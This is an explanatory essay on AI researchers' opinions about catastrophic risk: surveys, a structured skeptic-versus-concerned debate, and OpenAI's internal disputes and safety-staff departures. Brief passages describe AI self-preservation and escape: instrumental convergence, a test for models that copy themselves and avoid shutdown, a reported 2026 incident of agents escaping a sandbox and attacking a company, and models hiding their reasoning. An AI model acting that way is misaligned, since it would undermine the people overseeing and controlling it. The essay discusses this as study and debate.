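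Many respondents held beliefs from both clusters. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The spread of the answers also rules out an extreme split, though not a milder one. The standard deviations for Field's statements lie between 1.0 and 1.3. Two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale would give 2, and an even spread over all five answers would give 1.4, but two milder camps, one answering 2 and the other 4, would give a figure similar to Field's.

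Field's clusters predict how fast people want AI to advance. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that humans can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it rated it 1.8. A manager might reasonably expect an engineer from the second group to favour delays, but Field did not measure how often anyone raises false alarms about a particular model, which the manager needs to know. Industry staff were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

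### One range of opinion or two groups

AI Impacts has collected much larger samples. In December 2024 it sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and it published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that 1,580 qualifying people took part. Of these, 1,489 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their average estimate was 18.2% and the median was 10%.

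Of those who answered, 49% gave less than 10%, 25% gave at least 10% but less than 25%, and 26% gave 25% or more. If researchers formed two well-separated camps, few would fall in the middle band, but a quarter did. The published figures therefore fit a continuum better than a gap, though three bands are too coarse to rule out a separate cluster close to zero.

The share of these researchers who count as doom-leaning therefore depends on the threshold. Half of them qualify at 10%, and a quarter at 25%. The engineer who said 30% at lunch would be in the top quarter, and perhaps slightly more unusual than that, because that estimate covered only extinction.

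The median had been 5% in 2023, but it may have doubled without many people changing their minds. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* noted that two similar questions had produced medians of 5% and 10%, possibly because both were popular answers and the middle respondent was close to the divide between them. In that case, a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other.

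Researchers labelled optimists or pessimists about AI also often have both hopes and fears. In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, so about a third of all respondents were both hopeful and worried. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

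A high estimate of the chance of catastrophe also does not show what a researcher wants done. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both this question and the one about catastrophe, at least 17% gave catastrophe a chance of 10% or more but did not choose a slower pace.

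Many researchers also worry more about problems other than extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in free-text answers. A colleague with a high p(doom) may therefore raise many concerns unrelated to extinction.

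In a newer and far smaller poll, many researchers also gave answers between the extremes. Cybernews, a technology publication, asked 103 researchers in October 2026 whether a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not plausible at all.

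Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and a person's views on AI risk may influence whether they respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up about 34% of those invited in 2024, compared with 51% of respondents. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about AI's potential.

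The bigger problem for the engineer's case is that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts used to find researchers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half and thought the companies could stop on their own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, but he stays because he believes his work lowers the risk. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample. Still, most managers would call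 both men doom-leaning, yet the two draw different conclusions about working at an AI company.

### Familiarity with safety research

Field suspects that many skeptics simply do not know the research. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AIs with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Another was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never come across the term or had only heard of it, and for scalable oversight the share was 58%. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is actually the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

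People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that humans can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field describes the general link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people called catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of -0.23).

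Researchers who have read about AI safety may be more worried because the literature persuaded them, or because worried people are more likely to seek it out. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers are worried to begin with, and that 60% of the worried read about AI safety but only 20% of the rest do. Even if reading never changes anyone's mind, 18 of the 32 readers (56%) would be worried, compared with 12 of the 68 non-readers (18%). Field's recruiting could also have contributed to the link, because people who join a safety fellowship are usually worried already and learn the vocabulary of AI safety there.

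Field ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. This is weak evidence against the idea that learning causes concern, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text.

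Even if the literature does make people worried, that would not show they are right to worry, because a mistaken book can also persuade its readers. A skeptic could also apply Field's argument to the safety researchers, who knew somewhat less than others about ordinary machine learning. If ignorance of instrumental convergence explains some people's calm, the safety researchers' fear might likewise come from not knowing how models work. Finding out who is right requires examining the arguments and how AI systems behave.

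The familiarity gap matters to the engineer because a manager who has never heard of instrumental convergence may learn nothing from the term except which camp the engineer seems to belong to. The engineer can report the counts without using such terms.

### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of prediction, mostly on political events within the next two years. Some critics replied that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before. If skeptics were calm only because they didn't know the arguments, teaching them the arguments should make them more worried.

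For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how far apart researchers generally are.

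The skeptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists. Both groups debated on an online forum, and pairs from opposite sides held regular video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as that group stated them itself.

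| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has very bad effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
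| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Most of the small changes in participants' estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited an argument about the evidence, which was about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

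This result is strong evidence that ignorance does not explain these particular skeptics' views, and it makes it hard to believe that a reading list would bring the camps together. It does not refute Field, whose respondents had mostly spent far less time on the subject, and some participants still felt that the other side misunderstood them.

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. The concerned group also gave more weight to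 multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics distrusted as a guide to the future.

The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. A crux matters more if an answer that would change someone's estimate a lot is also reasonably likely. For a skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, a fairly good crux might have a 20% chance of a "yes" that raises the estimate to 3.4% and an 80% chance of a "no" that lowers it to 0.4%. The probability-weighted average of the two estimates must be 1%, because a person who expects to be more worried on average next year should be more worried today.

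This rule limits how much persuasion anyone can expect. To be consistent, a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Even a perfectly open-minded skeptic should therefore expect their estimate to change little most of the time, so a lack of movement over eight weeks is not in itself a sign of stubbornness.

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of this kind would shift their views, although theory had not. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without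 one. In July 2026, as SMARTmania recounts, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. That is closer to such a demonstration than anything the participants had seen in 2023, but nobody appears to have asked the 22 participants again.

An engineer is unlikely to change a manager's p(doom) in one conversation, given that 80 hours of moderated discussion did little to change participants' estimates, but the engineer doesn't need to. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction, and whether a model hides its reasoning today is much easier to check than what AI will do by 2100. The transcripts are also the kind of evidence that skeptics said they wanted. Some skeptics still took the risk seriously. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% risk was high,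 and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying.

### The question that no survey has asked

None of these surveys, and no other known survey, asked researchers how they weigh a colleague's warning. Rosenberg and colleagues came closest. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own members would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. They think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons, but it could also be because people like to agree with their friends. They did not ask how much anyone's views would change if members of the other group changed their minds. Nearly everyone rated their satisfaction with the other side, and 13 of the 22 were satisfied or very satisfied, but they could have enjoyed the debate without trusting the other side's judgment.

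Asking researchers outright whether they take doom-leaning colleagues less seriously would not work well, because few would admit to it and some would not know. A better survey would present the engineer's counts and request for a delay as coming from an unnamed colleague, and then ask:

*How likely is it that the model has a serious problem?*

Some respondents, chosen at random, would also read that the colleague puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 30%. Others would read that the colleague puts it below 1%, and the rest would learn nothing about the colleague's views. The difference between the groups' average answers would measure how much respondents discount the warning because of those views. Respondents should also estimate how often this colleague would send such a warning about a model with no problem. If they assumed a higher false-alarm rate for the colleague with the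 30% estimate, a company could compare that assumption with its records of past warnings. If they assumed the same rate but still gave the warning less weight, something other than expected false alarms would explain the discount.

Such a survey would need more people from AI companies than Field reached. If individual answers typically differed from the average by 25 points, reliably detecting a 10-point discount would take about 100 respondents for each version, or 300 in all.

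## Camps inside OpenAI from 2018 to 2023

Surveys show what researchers believe, but not how colleagues inside a company treat them for it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has one of the fullest public records of this, partly because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder, went to trial in 2026. Former directors and employees testified in the case about disputes going back to 2018. Musk claimed that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had abandoned a charitable mission for profit. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

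### The 2018 meeting

In February 2018, Musk told a meeting of 50 or 60 employees, nearly the whole staff, that he was leaving OpenAI's board. Joshua Achiam, now the company's "chief futurist", had become a full-time employee about two months earlier. According to his account in Local News Matters, Musk said that Tesla might hire engineers whom OpenAI also wanted. Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against Google's DeepMind and wanted to build AGI faster on his own. Several safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam told him that racing was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass".

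Achiam and Musk both feared AGI, but they drew opposite conclusions about how fast to build it. Musk is therefore very unlikely to have dismissed Achiam's safety concern because he thought fear of AI was silly. He has put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes him telling the court how to keep AI from "killing us all". Lopatto (2026) reported during the trial that, by Achiam's account, Musk was worried at the meeting about what would happen if DeepMind reached AGI first.

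Achiam thought Musk "was just upset that he had been challenged". That fits Burris's finding that managers see employees who challenge them as less loyal and more threatening. Achiam was also very new, and he challenged Musk in front of almost everyone at the company.

Lopatto reports that Musk denied calling anyone a jackass, but testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass". Achiam, who told the court that his equity in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million, had a financial reason to favour the company. According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI's lawyers used Achiam's account to challenge Musk's image as a champion of AI safety.

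Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and another colleague, David Luan, gave Achiam a small golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." The judge did not admit it into evidence. The trophy supports Achiam's memory of a clash, though the inscription would fit Musk's wording almost as well.

The trophy is better evidence of how some colleagues felt about Achiam's challenge. They admired it enough to joke about it at the next all-staff meeting, and Achiam later moved into a senior job. So in 2018, an employee could challenge one of the most powerful people in the organization over safety and gain standing with at least some of the staff.

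### Hao's clans and nicknames

The best-known account of camps at OpenAI comes from the journalist Karen Hao. Intelligibberish (2026), a website that summarised her book *Empire of AI*, lists three: Exploratory Research, which wanted to advance what AI could do; Safety, which wanted to prevent catastrophe; and Startup, which wanted to sell products quickly. *Gods and Demons* (Hao, 2025), a chapter of the book, describes a "Safety clan" with many early followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources.

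Hao also uses the names "Doomers" and "Boomers", which she says became common nicknames for two movements in and around Silicon Valley. The Doomers included effective altruists and others worried about AI catastrophe. The Boomers' movement, effective accelerationism, began largely as a joke about effective altruism and treats faster technological progress as a moral duty. Some people saw Anthropic and OpenAI as representatives of the two movements, while others saw OpenAI as the place where the movements fought.

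Hao's account is good evidence that people around the industry recognised two sides. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's staff used the words "Doomers" and "clan" for each other at work, because she applies both to employees in her own narration. Staff may have used both words, but a manager could also have thought of the "Doomers" simply as the alignment team.

In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao says she doesn't believe AI will develop agency, and she describes the beliefs that AGI could solve every problem or kill everyone as "quasi-religious". That helps explain why she writes of adherents and dogma where members of the group might have written of colleagues and arguments, but it doesn't mean she is wrong about who belonged to the group. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI has not responded to the book, though Altman hinted in a post just before publication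 that people should read two other books about him instead.

The groups' work also overlapped. Hao lists several commercially valuable techniques that began as safety projects at OpenAI, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Many in the safety camp came to feel that Altman had turned their work against its purpose. A product manager could conclude from the same history that safety researchers were now objecting to a product they had helped build.

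### What the effective altruism label could tell a manager

According to Hao, people on effective altruist and AI safety forums urged each other to take jobs at leading AI companies, especially those, like OpenAI, that they thought needed watchdogs. A manager who knew this might suspect that an employee had joined to slow the company down. In the experiments on criticism from insiders and outsiders, people who had that kind of suspicion reacted more defensively. But an employee who joined to make OpenAI safer might still want it to succeed.

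A better reason for a manager to be cautious is that several people giving the same warning might be repeating one shared argument. Hao describes a community in the San Francisco area whose members largely worked, lived and went out with one another.

The label "effective altruist" is a crude guide to what somebody thinks about AI. Effective altruists also work on global health and on ending factory farming, and one who cares mostly about malaria nets may have no view on a model release. The label became less informative after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors and was later convicted of fraud. Many people in technology then stopped calling themselves effective altruists, although Hao writes that the movement's networks, values and vocabulary survived. A manager who relied on the label in 2023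 might therefore have overlooked people who had dropped it but kept their views, and a fraud unrelated to AI might have lowered the manager's opinion of those who still used it.

### Why people had joined OpenAI

In August 2022, three months before the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI safety researcher Jacob Hilton estimated that about 100 researchers there worked on capabilities (what models can do), 30 on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and 15 on policy (*Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton, 2022). Together they made up around half of the organization.

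Hilton had the strong impression, not based on a survey, that only a minority of employees would give reducing existential risk from AI as their top reason for joining, and that a much larger number would name reducing some kind of risk or another principle in OpenAI's charter. Existential risk was a more common motive among people who had joined to work on safety, and some others became concerned about it after they arrived. Capabilities researchers' views varied widely. Some thought AGI was far off and doubted that anyone could usefully reduce the risk yet, some were sympathetic but considered the problem outside their expertise, and some looked for ways to help with alignment.

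A person's team was therefore an unreliable sign of their camp. Suppose that 60% of the 45 alignment and policy researchers were doom-leaning, as were 20% of the 100 capabilities researchers. That would be 27 people in the first group and 20 in the second. A manager who assumed that everyone in the first group was doom-leaning and no one in the second was would misjudge 18 alignment and policy researchers and miss 20 of the 47 doom-leaning researchers, or 43%.

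Hilton also denied that OpenAI's leaders dismissed existential risk. He pointed out that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had started spending half his time on safety, and that at several recent meetings leaders had encouraged staff to learn about alignment. He thought the leaders differed from outside alignment researchers mainly in their predictions. They expected slower progress towards very powerful AI, were more hopeful about solving alignment by experiment, and worried more about bad actors getting AGI. If he was right, executives would have disagreed with many safety staff about what to do without finding those staff's fears ridiculous.

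Hilton's post has limits as evidence. He was an employee when he wrote it, and Altman and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reviewed a draft. In March 2026, he added that many of the claims were no longer true of OpenAI, that he no longer held many of the opinions, and that the company's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. This note most weakens his remarks about the leaders' intentions. His headcounts are harder to dismiss, since many colleagues could have corrected them.

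Fortune (2024) reports that hundreds of employees joined OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT, many from product, sales and marketing. Earlier staff had often come from AI research or the safety community. Going by Hilton's figures, OpenAI had about 290 employees in August 2022. By November 2023 it had roughly 770, so at most 38% of them had been there when he wrote. Most employees had therefore known the safety researchers for little more than a year, if at all, and people rely more on a label when they know little else about somebody.

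### The departures that led to Anthropic

According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, left in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Hao writes that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization. On this account, disagreement over AI risk had split OpenAI's senior staff three years before the board crisis.

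But Amodei also had complaints about Altman's behaviour. Hao says Amodei thought Altman had not been open about a deal with Microsoft and told people what they wanted to hear. *OpenAI #16* (thezvi), a blog post about a later investigation by The New Yorker, recounts that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. One was to keep the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first.

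Amodei connected these matters because he thought dishonesty in someone building AGI could endanger everybody. A listener who didn't share his fears could still have checked what Altman had told colleagues about the Microsoft deal, or whether the company was keeping its promise.

Some safety staff stayed at OpenAI after the departures. Hilton wrote that four of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time were still there in 2022, and that none of the seven had gone to Anthropic. Research on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, mostly stopped after Chris Olah, who led it, left to help found Anthropic. Hilton warned that what happened to one team did not give a complete picture of the split.

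Anthropic's existence gave colleagues a new reason to distrust safety staff, who might sympathise with a competitor or be about to join it. No account of these years describes a manager rejecting a test result for that reason. Ties to Anthropic were not disqualifying later, either. OpenAI hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026, and Altman said he would "sleep better tonight", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

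### The board's dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid". He returned within days, after about 700 employees, around 90% of the staff, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The letter is weak evidence about the safety camp, because the roughly 70 people who did not sign outnumber all the alignment and policy researchers Hilton had counted in 2022.

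Observers quickly tried to explain the crisis by the division between the camps. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split*, a press article from that week, called the board's reasons unclear and mentioned rumours that Altman was selling products too fast to consider safety. Hao likewise presents the crisis as a clash between the two ideologies.

The case that effective altruism motivated the directors rests largely on their connections. Helen Toner, one of the four who removed Altman, had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that used effective altruist ideas to guide its AI safety grants. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Toner had also published a paper in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Any of this could make a suspicious reader think the directors were acting for the effective altruism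 movement or for Anthropic.

After the dismissal, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever, also a director, testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement". He said Toner had suggested the merger, but Toner publicly disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Even if Sutskever's memory is right, the talks began after the board had removed Altman, so they could show where some directors looked for help once the company was in danger of collapse, but not why they had removed him.

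### Reasons the directors gave

Toner testified in 2026 that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that she attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior", including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than to any single act. For example, she said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media, as the Daily Journal also reports.

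Tasha McCauley, another director, described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in testimony quoted by The Mendocino Voice (2026). She had also heard that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty.

Directors accused of acting on ideology would prefer to talk about honesty, which more people care about than the risk of extinction. But Toner had given some of the same reasons in a 2024 podcast, and Murati's testimony was similar. Her testimony is harder to attribute to ideology, because she ran technology at a company that was selling its models and nobody in these accounts puts her in the safety camp. Fortune cites Hao's report that in 2023 Murati told staff she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever said something similar,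 but he is a less useful witness on this point because he was so involved in safety work by then.

Safety did play a part in the directors' distrust. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* names the release of GPT-4 in India as one of the board's red flags. It also reports that Altman lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, whose paper had implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. If Altman did want Toner gone, her public criticism would be enough to explain why, since people dislike insiders who criticise the group in front of outsiders. Her connections to effective altruism could have made him resent the criticism more, but this evidence doesn't show whether they did.

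### The answers from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff at the time that the board had not acted in response to the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", according to a memo obtained by The Washington Post. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Altman testified in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. McCauley recalled that she and other directors had heard that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

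Lightcap and the directors disagreed about who was at fault, but both described a conflict over communication and trust. Because they were opponents, their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone. However, both sides also had reasons to avoid a public argument about whether OpenAI's models were dangerous.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped Altman look for new directors. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions came from a safety background. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem and that the board needed enough maturity to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up", GeekWire reports. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. Nadella might have chosen differently if he had heard a specific safety concern, but he testified that the board gave him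 no explanation beyond its public statement.

Employees had no more information when the board announced its decision. With no facts to check, they had to judge the directors by what they already knew or assumed about them, so the affiliation with effective altruism could easily have influenced their judgment. The board could have told them that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, which employees could have checked whatever they thought of effective altruism.

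## The 2024 departures of OpenAI safety staff as evidence

In the year after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, many of the employees who worked on the dangers of future AI left the company. Their departures count as evidence here only if managers ignored their warnings because of their perceived views on AI risk. Commentators often treat the departures as proof that OpenAI had stopped listening to these employees, but managers can ignore a warning for many other reasons.

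### Who left and what they said

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024. He had worked on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. He posted a notice about some of his work there but gave no reason for leaving, and when somebody asked why, he answered "no comment".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had researched AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, quit in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly in its attempt to build AGI. The New York Times reported that he had told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed.

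Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman. He announced his departure in May, the day after the company released GPT-4o. He criticised nobody and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned at almost the same time and gave his reasons on X a few days later. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models. Later that month he joined Anthropic.

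John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and do more hands-on research, and that a lack of support for alignment work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October after six years. He told colleagues in a farewell message, reproduced in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. In a longer essay, he wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable and that he had helped to write OpenAI's, but that for him they had "become too much". He added that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

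Rosie Campbell also worked on AGI readiness. She left after OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving the team. Team members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. In May 2026 she testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that she said the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there.

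### What the complaints were about

These seven people and their later public statements can be sorted by what they alleged.

| Complaint about OpenAI | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Too few resources for safety work | Leike, Kokotajlo, Campbell |
| Priority for products or speed over safety | Leike, Kokotajlo, Campbell |
| Limits on publishing | Brundage, Kokotajlo |
| Distrust of the company or its leaders | Kokotajlo, Saunders |
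| Marginalization of safety staff | Kokotajlo |
| Disbelief because of a perceived camp | None of the seven |

Saunders appears in the table because of a letter he and Kokotajlo sent to a California state senator in August 2024. OpenAI had opposed the senator's AI safety bill, and the two men wrote that the company's objections did "not seem in good faith".

Of the departing staff, Kokotajlo came closest to alleging that safety concerns were discounted because of the perceived views of the people raising them. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, quotes him as saying that people who mainly thought about AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". But he identified these people by their work rather than by their views on AI risk. A company can marginalize work because it earns nothing, while still believing what the people who do it say.

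He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. If he is right, this is nearly the opposite of concerns being discounted, because a communications department has most reason to hold back a worrying paper when it expects readers to believe it.

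An executive who shared all of Leike's fears might also have denied his team computing power and given it to a product team, expecting a less careful rival to win otherwise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Obsolete cites a report in Fortune that the team never received its share. The promise covered four years, so a shortage in the first ten months did not necessarily break it.

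OpenAI's leaders also said they agreed with some of these concerns. Kokotajlo reported that Altman claimed to agree with him in 2023. When Leike resigned, Altman wrote that "he's right we have a lot more to do". Brundage didn't expect the leadership to dispute how unprepared the company was. This counts against the idea that executives openly dismissed the warnings as doomer fantasies. It doesn't show what they privately thought, because agreeing is easy and is often the quickest way to end a conversation with someone you don't take seriously.

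The absence of complaints about camp is also weak evidence because speakers can't see a listener discounting their concerns. The engineer whose transcripts go unopened learns only that nobody replied, not that the manager was thinking about a remark at lunch. Leike could see that his team was short of computing power, but not why. People who suspect their colleagues see them as doomers may also prefer to leave this out of a public statement, since it invites readers to see them the same way.

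OpenAI's replies mostly described its safety work. In a joint statement after Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pointed to the company's framework for assessing dangerous capabilities. They wrote that they did not yet know when future systems would be safe enough to release, and that it was fine if this caused delays. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record and considered "rigorous debate" about risks crucial. The company had also set up a board-level safety committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. These steps could improve safety decisions, but they don't address Leike's claim about computing power or Kokotajlo's claim about how the company treated people like him.

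### What leavers were free to say

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed. OpenAI had done this since at least 2019, according to Obsolete. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, Altman apologised, Kokotajlo kept his equity, and OpenAI told most former employees that it would release them from the promise or did not intend to enforce it. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's earned equity.

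These agreements make it hard to interpret the silence of people who left before June 2024. Suppose half of all leavers have a serious grievance and the other half have no complaints. If 30% of those with a grievance keep quiet even when they are free to speak, a silent leaver has a 23% chance of having one. If a contract raises that share to 80%, the chance rises to 44%, barely below the 50% a listener would have assumed before knowing whether the person had spoken.

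Sutskever's warm farewell is similarly uninformative. Piper noted that Sutskever and OpenAI had agreed not to disparage each other, and he did not appear to be among those the company released from such a promise.

Money may not have been the main pressure, though. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, had signed the agreement but said the financial penalty never affected her decisions. She thought other things did more to stop researchers criticising AI companies in public. Researchers had promised to keep what they had seen confidential. Companies could also make life harder for a critic's colleagues, or become less keen to work with the critic. Many researchers also wanted to be neutral experts rather than advocates. This last pressure resembles a fear of being identified with a camp, but Barnes was describing public criticism, and a researcher who avoids it may still be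 blunt with a manager.

Colleagues told Brundage they were sad to lose someone so willing to raise concerns. He replied in his farewell message that people "almost always" overestimate how much speaking up will hurt them, and he warned them against groupthink. His view fits Detert and Edmondson's finding that many employees hold untested beliefs about the dangers of speaking up. But he had been at OpenAI for six years and his job was to advise the executives and the board, so speaking up may have been less risky for him than for an engineer who had just joined.

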